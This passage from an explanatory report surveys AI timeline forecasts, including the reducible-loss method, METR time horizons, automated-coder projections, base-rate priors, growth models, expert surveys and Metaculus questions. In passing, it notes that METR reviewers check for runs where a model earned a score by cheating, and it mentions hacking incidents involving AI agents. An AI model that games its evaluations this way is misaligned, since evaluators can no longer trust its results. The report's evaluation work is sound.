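1. Split the loss into two parts. Even a perfect predictor would have some loss, because people's next words are partly unpredictable. The rest, the *reducible loss*, measures how far the model's text differs statistically from human text.
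2. Turn the reducible loss into a length of text. Each token gives an ideal judge a little evidence about whether a person or a model wrote it, and the reducible loss is roughly the average amount of evidence per token.
3. Allow for human judges, who miss much of that evidence and therefore need more text.
4. Choose a length that matters, such as that of a scientific paper, and use the scaling law to find the compute that would make the loss low enough.

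Suppose a model's reducible loss is 0.1 and the judge wants odds of 100 to 1, whose natural logarithm is 4.6. An ideal judge would need 4.6 divided by 0.1, or 46 tokens. If a human expert needs 50 times as much text, the model can pass for a person for about 2,300 tokens. To pass for 23,000 tokens, about the length of a long paper, the model would need a reducible loss of 0.01. In the scaling law that DeepMind measured for its Chinchilla language model, reducible loss is roughly proportional to compute to the power of −0.15, so this tenfold cut would take a few million times as much compute.

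The result is an upper bound on the compute needed, because perfect imitation is harder than competence. A model could do excellent research in a style any expert would recognise as a machine's, and it would then need less compute than the method estimates. The bound fails if the scaling law stops holding at larger scales, or if human text leaves out something the job requires.

One commenter on Barnett's post about the method argued that the supposedly unavoidable part of the loss is only the limit for one network design and one set of training data. The commenter added that people are probably much worse than GPT models at predicting tokens. That comparison is irrelevant, because the method measures how closely a model's text resembles human text. The objection about the unavoidable loss is more serious, because researchers estimate that loss by extending a fitted curve. Once the reducible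 loss is down to 0.01, an error of 0.01 in the estimate could double the reducible loss or bring it to zero.

Another commenter pointed out that AI companies have probably already trained on all the scientific papers they could get. If so, more data could lower a model's average loss without making it better at science. Developers also now use *reinforcement learning*, which rewards a model for reaching a correct answer. This has produced much of the recent progress in coding and mathematics, but a scaling law for predicting text does not measure its effect.

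Epoch AI's *Direct Approach interactive model* combined the compute estimate with projections of spending and algorithmic progress. Epoch concluded that if current trends continued, they would probably produce AI with dramatic effects on science and economic growth within several decades, but did not present the output as the authors' overall view. The dates are sensitive to the same inputs as Cotra's. *XPT forecasts on some Direct Approach model inputs* used figures from the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament and found that assumptions about spending and algorithms caused most of the change in the result. Barnett wrote in *A proposed method for forecasting transformative AI* that the approach would most likely prove useless, although he thought existing AI timeline models were probably even worse.

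### METR's time horizon

METR instead tests models on tasks ranked by how long they take people. A model's *50% time horizon*, introduced in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), is how long skilled people take on tasks that the model completes with a 50% success rate. Its 80% horizon is the shorter task length at which it succeeds 80% of the time.

To compare models from GPT-2 onwards, METR combined three sets of tasks. Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* describes the easiest set as 66 single steps from a programmer's work, which take people between one and 30 seconds. RE-Bench, the hardest set, consists of problems on which most experts can make progress in eight hours. HCAST, a varied set of software tasks, fills much of the gap between them. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains how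 it turns the results into a horizon:

1. METR pays professionals, who have about five years' experience on average, to do the tasks as fast as they can. It takes the geometric mean of the successful times. For some tasks it has only an expert's estimate.
2. Each model attempts every task six times, with software tools and a limit on how long it can work. Reviewers check for runs in which the model earned a score by cheating.
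3. METR fits a logistic curve, which is S-shaped, to the model's successes and failures. The curve gives a probability of success for any task length.
4. The 50% and 80% horizons are the lengths at which the curve crosses those probabilities.

The curve has a simple form:

odds of success = (h ÷ t)^b

Here t is the length of the task, h is the 50% horizon and b is how steeply success falls with length. If b is 1, doubling the length halves the odds of success. A model with a 50% horizon of 12 hours would then have odds of 4 to 1, or an 80% chance, on a three-hour task and a one-in-three chance on a 24-hour task.

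A model may consistently complete some tasks as long as its 50% horizon and consistently fail others. GPT-5, whose horizon METR put at about two and a quarter hours, always completed about a third of the tasks that took people between 90 minutes and three hours, always failed another third, and had mixed results on the rest. The horizon measures how long tasks take people, not how long the AI spends working, and AI is usually several times faster than people on the tasks it completes.

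Cotra's effective horizon length is how much experience it takes to tell whether a change to a model in training made it better or worse. METR's time horizon is a different quantity and cannot be put into Cotra's formula. A model with a long time horizon did not necessarily need a long effective horizon in training.

### The trend, and where the measurements run out

Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, lists 50% horizons of about 30 seconds for GPT-3.5, four minutes for GPT-4 in March 2023, 40 minutes for OpenAI's o1 in December 2024 and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. METR's original paper found that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019, possibly faster since 2024.

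METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) introduced a larger set of tasks and new estimates for 14 models. Most of the new estimates were within the uncertainty of the old ones. Based on these figures, *METR Time Horizons* put recent growth in time horizons at about tenfold a year, or a doubling every 3.6 months, up from about threefold a year before 2024.

Even forecasters who knew the trend underestimated it. In January 2026, Cotra, who now works at METR, predicted that the longest 50% horizon would be about 24 hours at the end of the year, with 20th and 80th percentiles of 15 and 40 hours. In March, she wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) that the forecast already felt much too conservative, because Opus 4.6 had reached about 12 hours with ten months left in the year.

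That 12-hour figure was very uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. To locate a horizon precisely, METR needs many tasks that the model usually completes and many that it usually fails. Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest tasks METR had, so the results put little limit on how high its horizon might be. METR also had few very long tasks, and it had guessed how long these took people more often than it had for shorter tasks. In May 2026, when it added Claude Mythos Preview to its tracker, METR warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its current tasks.

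The difficulty affected the trend as well as individual models. Lee wrote in April that nobody could tell whether the latest acceleration was real or a statistical artifact. In November, METR extended its measurements in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR added much longer and more open-ended tasks and found that some abilities were still improving exponentially. The models were weaker at tasks that needed judgment. METR's staff found none of the AI-designed evaluations useful, and people were better than the models at scoring philosophical arguments.

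### From a time horizon to an automated coder

The AI Futures Project, which produced *AI 2027*, uses METR's trend to forecast an *automated coder*, an AI so good that a leading AI company would rather dismiss all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. This milestone is narrower than PASTA, because research also requires deciding what is worth building and testing.

To date an automated coder this way, a forecaster has to choose the 80% horizon it would need. If it needs a horizon of one work-year, or 2,000 hours, the best 80% horizon in May 2026, about three hours, would have to grow about 670-fold, or about 9.4 doublings. That would happen by mid-2029 if the horizon doubled every four months, and by late 2031 if it doubled every seven.

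The forecast may also allow for doubling times that shrink. One argument for this is that someone who can manage a one-year project needs few new skills to manage a two-year one. Another is that AI that could do anything people can do would have no longest task, so its horizon would have to become infinite at some level of ability. The last column of the table shows an invented case in which the first doubling takes four months and each later one takes 10% less time than the last.

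| Required 80% horizon | Doublings from three hours | Four months each | Seven months each | Four months, then 10% shorter each time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One work-month (167 hours) | 5.8 | April 2028 | September 2029 | November 2027 |
| One work-year (2,000 hours) | 9.4 | June 2029 | October 2031 | June 2028 |
| Three work-years (6,000 hours) | 11.0 | January 2030 | October 2032 | August 2028 |

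In the last column, the horizon becomes infinite after 40 months, in September 2029, so raising the required horizon soon makes almost no difference to the date. But when METR compared possible trends in March 2025, an exponential fitted far better than a hyperbola, a curve that reaches infinity on a definite date. Growth has since been faster than the long-run average, but it may have risen once to a higher steady rate rather than kept accelerating.

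The AI Futures Project's own model relates the horizon to effective compute rather than directly to the calendar, and it includes AI's contribution to further research. Its dates would therefore be later if compute growth slowed and earlier if AI contributed more to research.

### Two checks on the horizon method

By August 2026, the AI Futures Project regarded its reliance on time horizons as a serious weakness. Nobody knew how long a horizon an automated coder would need, or whether any finite horizon would be enough, and reasonable people disagreed about how much the doubling time would shorten. The project added two other ways to estimate the date.

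One method uses *coding uplift*, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers. The simplest version assumes that the uplift minus one doubles at regular intervals. Kokotajlo estimated that AI made engineers twice as fast in August 2026, that the doubling time was five months, and that an automated coder would correspond to an uplift of 20. The uplift minus one must therefore rise from 1 to 19, which takes about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, and gives a date around May 2028.

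The starting value is hard to measure. Surveys of Anthropic's staff implied that uplift had risen from 1.25 to 4 in seven months, but they probably overstate it. A METR study found an uplift of only 1.04 to 1.2, which METR thought was too low because programmers who expected AI to help were less willing to take part. Starting from 1.04 instead of 2 would require almost nine doublings and move Kokotajlo's date to spring 2030.

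The other check relates the leading AI company's annual revenue to the Epoch Capabilities Index. So far, revenue has grown about tenfold for every 15 points on the index. The forecasters guess how much a company would earn when it first had an automated coder, then estimate when the index will reach the corresponding score. Revenue also depends on profit margins and on how much compute a company reserves for customers. The forecasters gave the most weight to uplift, mainly because the level of uplift that would correspond to an automated coder is clearer than the level of revenue or the time horizon.

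The three methods produced similar dates, which made Kokotajlo slightly more confident. But their agreement is weak support, because the same people chose the inputs for all three. They said they might have subconsciously favoured their existing views, although they had tried not to look at the results while choosing.

Actual progress can also be compared with *AI 2027*, a scenario in which full automation of coding leads to superintelligence during 2027. In February, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) calculated in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that measurable progress was about 65% as fast as in the scenario. By August the project's estimate was 70–90%. At 75% of the scenario's pace, an automated coder would arrive in mid-2027, and at 60% in early 2028. Coding and research uplift lagged well behind the other measures, which the forecasters attributed partly to having overestimated uplift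 at the scenario's start.

### How the forecasts moved in 2026

AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median for an automated coder from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030. Both had estimated a shorter doubling time, four months for Kokotajlo and 4.5 for Lifland. Kokotajlo had also been impressed by Opus 4.6 and cut the 80% horizon he thought necessary from three years to one. At four months per doubling, that cut alone makes the date about six months earlier. The medians moved slightly earlier again in August.

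A much larger revision followed in November, after METR spent 11 weeks studying Anthropic from the inside. In September, Anthropic had reported finding no sustained twofold acceleration. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that METR found the company's benchmark scores had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR attributed perhaps 80% of the acceleration to AI.

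In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated from this that AI was making progress 1.7 times as fast. They now thought a *superhuman AI researcher* would probably arrive in 2027, unless someone deliberately slowed development substantially. A company with such a system would rather rely on AI alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI. This milestone is harder than an automated coder, and in August Kokotajlo had given it only a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. The forecasters also gave a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would arrive before 2028.

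Before the new evidence, Lifland and colleagues' model had assigned less than a 4% probability to a speedup of at least 1.7 by November, even with Kokotajlo's inputs, which gave the fastest progress. They then kept only the simulated futures that matched the estimate, and in those the median date for a superhuman AI researcher was February 2027. The date was later when they also required a speedup of 1.2 in May. Simpler extrapolations gave dates from July 2027 to mid-2028.

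The forecast depends heavily on one number because it uses only the small share of the model's runs that match it. METR said the true overall acceleration could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR also warned that the benchmark index measures tasks that are easy to check, which could exaggerate the improvement, and that growth from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow. Anthropic removed from the public version most of the evidence METR considered most useful, so outsiders cannot check the conclusion. But METR thought its figure could understate future progress if AI took over more research tasks.

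Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes about AI in his newsletter, argued in *Quickly, There's No Time* that the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 was below 50%, though not far below. He worried that some forecasters had overreacted and were treating superintelligence in 2027 as the expected outcome. He also thought many of them should have updated their forecasts months earlier, based on what Anthropic and OpenAI had said about their progress.

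### How closely do the tasks resemble real work?

Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, argues that we can learn almost nothing from METR's measurements about whether AI will replace knowledge workers. He considers the tasks contrived and the sample of people timed on them too small and biased. Mistakes rarely carry a penalty, for example, and none of the tasks involves working with other agents. METR agrees that its tasks are cleaner than most jobs. It also says its human times are probably too long, because the people it hires know less about each task than someone who does similar work every day.

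A consistent error in the timings would shift the forecast date less than Witkin's criticism suggests. If every human time were three times too long, every horizon would be too, but the doubling time would stay the same. The date would move by the time 1.6 doublings take, or about six months at the faster rate. The error would matter more if it varied with the length of the task, which is possible because METR had to guess more of the times for the longest tasks.

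Choosing different tasks can change the horizon itself much more. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) extended the method to areas such as self-driving and computer use, and found similar exponential trends but very different horizons. METR expects horizons across all valuable work to vary by several orders of magnitude. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* estimates that horizons are about 20 times longer than METR's on software tasks that are easy and cheap to check, but only a third to a half as long on typical tasks inside AI companies. A model with a 12-hour horizon on METR's tasks would then have a horizon of about 240 hours on the easily checked tasks and four to six hours on the typical company tasks.

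Evidence from real work became available in 2026. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports how often its agents completed research tasks without help. Between March and October, the success rate rose from 23% to 46% on tasks that would take people two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks that would take four to eight. The agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs but only 35% at launching them.

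In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam used figures from OpenAI and Google to argue that the tasks AI can handle at work are much shorter than those it can handle on benchmarks, and that the gap is growing. He found that OpenAI's internal 80% horizon grew far more slowly between June and October than METR's trend or *AI 2027* would imply.

OpenAI's success rates support Naam on the level of the time horizon but are more mixed on its growth. Even in October, agents completed fewer than half of the two-to-four-hour tasks. In March, doubling the length of a task roughly halved the odds of success, from 0.30 to 0.15. By October, the odds had risen to about 2.9 times their March level for the shorter tasks and 3.6 times for the longer ones. Based on the March relationship between length and odds, these gains are equivalent to 1.5 to 1.9 doublings of the horizon in seven months, or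 one every four to five months, which is close to METR's recent trend.

Naam could still be right about the 80% horizon, because agents improved less on the shorter tasks. If they improved even less on tasks that take minutes, they would be learning to complete harder tasks occasionally without becoming much more reliable at easy ones. A company that wanted to lay off its engineers would care more about reliability. OpenAI also estimated the task lengths and success rates itself, and its researchers may have changed which tasks they gave agents as the agents improved.

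### Will the fast doubling continue?

*METR Time Horizons* forecasts that growth will slow in 2026 or 2027. Companies could expand reinforcement learning very quickly while it used a small part of their compute, but once it takes up a sizable share, it can grow only about as fast as their total compute. Even so, according to the post, the current rate suggests a median of three years until AGI. METR's November update did not find that exponential growth had ended, but it is too early to rule out this slowdown.

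Multiplying task length by the same factor may also take more progress at some lengths than at others. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) analysed results from 26 AI systems on 228 tasks. Between about two and 30 minutes, longer tasks were barely harder for AI, so going from three minutes to 30 took much less improvement than going from 30 minutes to five hours. The best models crossed most of that range between GPT-4 and o1, so some of the rapid growth in time horizons in those years may reflect the tasks rather than faster progress. This cannot explain the later growth from 40 minutes to 12 hours.

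The same problem could affect the much longer extrapolation to a work-year, for which METR's original tasks provide no evidence. Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that no measure of AI ability has equal units the way the Celsius scale does. If so, a straight line on METR's chart is an observed pattern, and forecasters have no theory for predicting how far it should continue.

### Pauses and unreleased models

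These forecasts also leave out decisions to slow down. In August 2026 the AI Futures Project realised its members had been inconsistent about this, and began giving dates that assume development goes as fast as is technically feasible. It considered such forecasts more informative than trying to guess how governments and companies would act. If a serious slowdown happens, readers who overlook this assumption will have a date that is too early.

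A slowdown was a real possibility by then. After several hacking incidents involving AI agents, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for AI companies to slow development voluntarily. According to The Indian Express, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported the call, while Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, and President Donald Trump opposed it.

A six-month halt in training would push back the date given by a simple extrapolation by about six months. If companies continued to build data centres and improve algorithms during the halt, they could recover some of the lost time. Delaying only the release of models would affect METR's public chart, because METR publishes horizons only for public models, but it would not slow progress inside the companies. Anthropic trained three models between July and October 2026 that it had not released when METR reported on the company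 in November. The public trend could therefore flatten while the AI that companies use for their own research kept improving.

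## What do forecasts from base rates, surveys and forecasting platforms say?

Some forecasters predict when AGI will arrive based on how long people have already been trying to build it, how fast the world economy has grown, or what well-informed people expect. They don't measure what AI systems can do or estimate how much compute AGI would need.

### Counting years of failure

Davidson (2021), in *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, imagined someone who went into isolation in 1956, when AI research began. Each year this person learns only how many researchers and how much compute went into AI, and whether anyone has built AGI. Davidson asked what probability the person should give in 2021 to AGI arriving by the end of 2036. By AGI he meant programs that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, at no greater cost.

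He started with a rule that the mathematician Laplace proposed for estimating the chance that the sun will rise tomorrow. The rule treats each day as a trial with a fixed but unknown chance of success, and assumes at the start that every possible chance is equally likely. After N sunrises and no failures, the probability of another is (N + 1) ÷ (N + 2). If each year is a trial for AGI, the 64 years without success from 1956 to 2020 give a 1 in 66 chance of success in the next year and about 20% over the next 16.

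Davidson thought this was much too high. The rule implies that a forecaster in 1956 should have given AGI a 50% chance of arriving within a year and a 91% chance within ten years, although ambitious research projects rarely succeed in their first year. The result also depends on an arbitrary choice of time unit, since counting months instead of years raises the ten-year figure to 99%.

He therefore let the forecaster choose the chance of success in the first year. If that chance is 1/N, then in the simplest version of his method the chance in the next year, after n failures, is:

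1 ÷ (N + n)

His central choice was 1/300, so after 64 failures the chance is 1/364. Another failed year would lower it to 1/365, and so on. The probability that all of the next 16 years fail is:

363/364 × 364/365 × … × 378/379 = 363/379

The chance of at least one success is the remaining 16/379, or about 4%.

Sixty-four years of failure lower the yearly chance only from 1/300 to 1/364, so they are weak evidence against AGI arriving soon. The result depends mostly on the first-year chance. Davidson favoured values from 1/1000 to 1/100, which he chose by comparing AGI with other kinds of invention. For example, he listed 11 ambitious goals of scientific fields, which took a median of 75 years to reach. The list leaves out goals not yet reached, and Davidson considered all his comparisons fairly weak.

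A calendar year is also a questionable unit for counting trials, because far more people work on AI now than in 1956. Davidson repeated the calculation with each trial defined as a percentage increase in the total research ever done, or in the compute used for the largest systems. Suppose, for illustration, that total research doubled every eight years on average before 2020 and will double every four years afterwards. The 16 years to 2036 would then contain four doublings instead of two, making success about twice as likely. Compute was growing faster still, so defining trials by compute raises the probability further.

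| What counts as a trial | Low first-trial chance | Central | High | High, counting only from 2000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A calendar year | 1% | 4% | 9% | 12% |
| Growth in research effort | 2% | 8% | 15% | 25% |
| Growth in compute | 2% | 15% | 22% | 28% |

The last column starts in 2000 because Davidson estimated that computing power comparable to a brain's became affordable around then. Someone who thinks serious attempts were impossible before 2000 would count only 20 failures.

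Davidson gave a weight of 30% to each of the three ways of counting and 10% to the possibility that AGI can never be built. He then reduced the weight of versions in which AGI was likely to be built before 2020. This gave an 8% probability of AGI by 2036 and 20% by 2100. Other choices he found plausible gave 1% to 18% by 2036.

A commenter on *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”* argued that the method is useless because nobody can say what the "first trial" of building AGI was or give it a sensible probability. Davidson defends the trials as only a device for spreading probability over time. He also tried models in which researchers must complete several steps in order. These gave much lower probabilities in the early years, but after a few decades their probabilities were within a factor of two of the simpler method's.

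A larger problem is that the method ignores how close AI seems to be. In 2021 Davidson thought this made its near-term probabilities too high, since the best systems were nowhere near AGI. Now it makes them too low. If the years 2021 to 2026 count as six more failures, the calendar-year version gives a chance of only 10/379, or 2.6%, for the ten years to 2036, regardless of what AI learned to do in those six years. The result is best read as a starting estimate, made before looking at the technology.

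### The long acceleration of the world economy

Economic history suggests a much earlier date. *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (Roodman, 2020) studied estimates of world output from 10,000 BCE, when it was about $1.6 billion a year in 1990 dollars, to 2019, when it was $73.6 trillion. On average, the economy grew faster as it became larger. Roodman attributed this to a feedback loop in which a larger economy supports more people and research, and the resulting ideas enlarge the economy further.

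His simplest example starts with one unit each of labour, capital, skills and technology, which produce one unit of output. Over a generation, people reinvest enough to double all four. Doubling the first three doubles output, and doubling technology doubles it again, so output quadruples. The next generation has four times as much to reinvest, which is enough to triple every input and raise output ninefold.

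Roodman fitted a model of accelerating growth, with random shocks, to the historical estimates. Projected forward, it reaches infinite output in a median year of 2047, with a 95% range of 16 years on either side. *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate* (Roodman 2026) reports the same median. Roodman doesn't think output can be infinite, but he takes the result as a sign that growth could accelerate dramatically again, and he considers AI the most plausible cause. If so, transformative AI might arrive around when the model projects the acceleration.

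The main weakness of this argument is that growth stopped accelerating decades ago, and since 1990 it has been slower than the model predicts from earlier history. The model implies growth of about 7% for 2020. If it starts instead from the roughly 3.5% growth of recent decades, its median date for growth of 30% a year moves from 2043 to about 2075.

The feedback loop has also changed. People in richer countries now have fewer children, so more output no longer leads to more people. AI could restore the loop by letting companies turn money into more artificial researchers. But the growth model would then describe growth after such AI exists, and we could not use it to predict when someone will build it. A similar projection has already failed. In 1960, Heinz von Foerster and colleagues extrapolated world population to infinity on Friday 13 November 2026, apparently as a joke, but population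 growth began to slow after 1968.

Economists also disagree about whether the historical data show a steady acceleration or a few separate jumps. One reply in the discussion of Ben Garfinkel's *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* defends steady acceleration. It estimates that the growth rate is proportional to the size of the economy raised to the power of 0.55, so an economy that doubles in size grows about 1.5 times as fast. Cold Takes' *A note on historical economic growth* judges steady acceleration a reasonable but ambiguous fit to the data.

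### What AI researchers answer

The largest surveys of AI researchers come from AI Impacts, which ran them in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024 with very similar questions. It invites people who have recently published at leading AI venues, which were two conferences for the first two surveys and six venues for the later ones.

Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) describes the latest survey. AI Impacts sent invitations to 19,874 addresses in December 2024 and received 2,052 responses, about 10%. It analysed 1,580 of them after removing people it had invited by mistake. It published the results in September 2026, so the responses predate nearly two years of AI progress.

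AI Impacts asks about two milestones. High-level machine intelligence, in its stricter sense, is AI that can do every task, unaided, better and more cheaply than human workers. *Full automation of labour* comes when, for any occupation, people could build machines to do it better and more cheaply than human workers. Some participants give the year by which they think a milestone has a stated probability of being reached, and others give the probability that it will be reached by a stated year. All assume that science continues without major disruption.

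| Survey | Participants | 50% chance of AI doing all tasks | 50% chance of AI doing all occupations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 738 | about 2060 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 2116 |
| 2024 | 1,580 | 2042 | 2098 |

In the 2016 survey, researchers expected AI to be able to do all tasks by 2061, a wait of 45 years. By 2024, the expected wait had fallen to 18 years. Most of that change came in the 14 months between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, when OpenAI released ChatGPT and GPT-4.

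In the 2024 survey, asking about occupations instead of tasks made the forecast date 56 years later. The gap is hard to justify, because an occupation consists of tasks, so AI that could do every task could also do every occupation. Slow adoption can't explain the gap, since both questions ask only what machines *could* do. AI Impacts does not know the reason, but perhaps people asked about occupations think of particular jobs, such as nursing, that they find hard to imagine a machine doing.

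*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting methods, replaces the exact wording of the milestone for tasks with the weaker definition from the 2014 survey, which covers only most professions. With that definition, a large gap between the two dates would make sense.

AI Impacts' *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* recommends combining the answers about tasks with those about occupations, and showing how much individuals disagree. A combined date would be later than 2042, the figure people usually quote from the latest survey. Combining the answers avoids ignoring half of the evidence, but does not show which question people answered more sensibly.

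The sample may be biased in both directions. People who expect AI to progress quickly may be more likely to make a career of it. But researchers at the leading AI companies are probably underrepresented, because those companies now publish less at the venues from which AI Impacts draws its sample.

A much easier definition produces much earlier dates. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026) reports a survey of 103 AI researchers that the news site Cybernews ran in October 2026. Cybernews defined AGI as a system that can do a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person, including tasks it was not trained for. About 22% of the researchers said AGI already existed, 24% expected it within two years, and 19% in three to five years. The later date and smaller sample may explain part of the difference from AI Impacts, but nobody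 could claim that AI already meets the AI Impacts definition, which requires it to do *every* task better and more cheaply than people.

### The Forecasting Research Institute's panel

The Forecasting Research Institute surveys a regular panel of AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives the panel's answers from April and May 2026. It set a demanding standard for AGI:

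- A commercially available system must outperform a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation, judged by how people performed in 2025.
- It must do so on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks in each occupation.
- Running it must cost no more than five times as much as the equivalent human labour.

The median expert gave an 80% chance that, before 2100, most of the panel would agree that such a system existed. Assuming that happens, the median year was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Superforecasters also gave 80%, with a median year of 2047.

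The 2050 date leaves out the 20% chance that the panel does not agree this century. Multiplying the experts' medians for the two questions gives a chance of roughly 20% by 2039 and 40% by 2050, reaching 50% only in the late 2050s. This is approximate because the two medians may come from different people.

The question is also about what the panel will say, not whether AGI will exist. Panelists could disagree about AGI for years after a company had built it, especially if nobody had tested it in every occupation. Readers of the Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP*, which announced the panel, objected that the institute had reported answers to another question of this kind as ordinary probabilities, and the institute corrected its report.

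In a question closer to the definition of transformative AI, the institute asked how AI's impact by 2040 would rank on a scale devised by the forecaster Nate Silver, which classes electricity as a "technology of the century" and agriculture as a "technology of the millennium". Experts on average gave a 35% chance that AI would rank with agriculture or higher, and superforecasters gave about 32%. Both figures exceed the roughly 20% chance of AGI by 2039. Although the institute reported averages for this question and medians for the AGI question, the answers suggest that many panelists think AI could transform the world before it meets this standard for AGI.

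Experts on the panel disagree a great deal. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) found that about half of the variation in forecasts came from differences between experts, and half from each expert's own uncertainty. When asked how likely AI was to solve or substantially help to solve a Millennium Prize Problem in mathematics by 2040, a quarter of experts said at least 81% and another quarter said at most 30%. Nearly all of the panel expected slower progress than the leaders of AI companies did.

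### Metaculus and its resolution terms

Metaculus is a website where anyone can enter predictions, which it combines into a community forecast. Its two best-known questions on AGI require a single system to pass every part of a set of tests.

To count as *weakly general AI*, a system must pass a fairly easy Turing test by conversing well enough to be taken for a person. It must also score at least 90% on a test of common-sense language understanding, reach the 75th percentile on the mathematics section of the SAT (a US college entrance exam), and learn to explore every room of the video game *Montezuma's Revenge* from less than 100 hours of play.

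*When will the first general AI system be devised* requires the system to pass a two-hour Turing test in which judges are told to ask difficult questions and can send images and audio as well as text. The system must also do well on broad tests of knowledge and programming, and be able to control a robot that assembles a complicated model car from written instructions. The Forecasting Research Institute's definition, by contrast, covers only non-physical work.

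The median dates for both Metaculus questions have moved later. In December 2024, the median for *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* (2020) was October 2026. By late July 2026, it had moved to August 2028, according to Metaculus's list of AGI questions. In February 2025, the median for *When will the first general AI system be devised* (2020) was April 2030. By March 2026, it had moved to September 2032, according to a copy of Metaculus's page, and by late July it was October 2032.

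AI improved rapidly over those months, so the delay probably has more to do with the tests than with the technology. A company has little commercial reason to enter its best model in an old style of Turing test or have it play an Atari game under the required conditions. A system could do most office work and still leave the question open because nobody had run one of the tests. The model car requirement could also delay the general question if robots improve more slowly than software. The dates are therefore poor estimates of when AI will be able to do cognitive work.

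### How have these groups' forecasts turned out?

None of these groups has a record on AGI itself, because no question about its arrival has resolved. On nearer events, they have most often erred by expecting too little. In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament, superforecasters badly underestimated both spending on training and progress in mathematics. AI systems achieved a gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025, an outcome to which superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance and experts 8.6% (Forecasting Research Institute, 2025).

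The participants had time to consider their answers, since the contest Hadshar describes ran for four months in four stages. It rewarded accurate predictions and reasons that persuaded others. One surprising result cannot show that a forecaster was badly calibrated, since events with a 2.3% chance sometimes happen. This one is more worrying because the errors on spending were in the same direction.

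The institute's panel made a similar mistake in 2026. When the survey opened on 20 April, the longest 80% time horizon METR had measured was 1.5 hours. Experts predicted it would reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year, and superforecasters predicted 3.5. On 8 May, while the survey was still open, METR published a figure of 3.1 hours for Claude Mythos Preview, so most of the growth both groups had expected by December had already happened.

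Forecasters who expected AGI sooner predicted benchmark results more accurately. AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* compares predictions from its previous survey with what happened in 2025. The combined forecast was about right on benchmarks, too low on AI companies' revenue and too high on how much attention the public would pay to AI. The forecasters chose to take the survey, so they are not a random sample. Their median date for AI that beats people at every cognitive task was 2030, but expecting AGI this early did not lead them to overestimate benchmark progress.

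On 64 yes-or-no questions about AI, Metaculus's community forecast did slightly better than chance, though the questions may have been unusually hard. Its *Brier score* was 0.207. This score is the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome (1 for yes, 0 for no), so a perfect forecaster scores 0 and someone who always answers 50% scores 0.25.

The case for asking AI researchers is that they know which problems their field has solved and which obstacles remain. Superforecasters often rely on the frequency of similar past events, which works badly when spending or ability is growing several-fold a year. The experts in the 2022 tournament were still wrong about the Olympiad, but they gave the correct outcome almost four times the probability that superforecasters did.

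However, knowing how to build AI does not make someone good at assigning probabilities to distant events. Researchers usually work on one narrow part of the field, and forecasting when AI could do all human work also requires judgments about economics and about jobs they have never done. The 56-year gap between their dates for all tasks and for all occupations suggests that many of them have no settled view. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* also mentions evidence, from a small set of past predictions, that people tend to predict AGI in 15 to 25 years, regardless of when they are asked. The AI Impacts dates for all tasks were more than 25 years away in the 2016 and 2022 surveys, but within that range in 2023 and 2024.

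Superforecasters have a good record on other subjects, but mostly on questions that resolve within a few years. They cannot learn from mistakes in their forecasts about 2050 until much later. When the Forecasting Research Institute asked both superforecasters and experts about AGI, the superforecasters' median was only three years earlier. The choice between the two groups therefore changes the date far less than the choice between the two questions in the AI Impacts survey.

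## Will AI automate research before it automates most other work?

The AI Futures Project forecasts when AI will take over AI research, while AI Impacts asks when machines could do every occupation. The date for AI research matters most to people who think automating research will quickly lead to automating everything else. The AI Futures Project holds this view, as does Forethought, a research organisation that studies how society could handle a rapid transition to advanced AI. Karnofsky's argument about PASTA also starts with research. Matthew Barnett and Ege Erdil instead expect AI to take over much of the ordinary economy before it can do all of a researcher's job.

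### The case for research first

The argument has four steps:

1. AI research happens almost entirely on computers. An agent can read papers, write code, start a training run and examine the results without touching any equipment.
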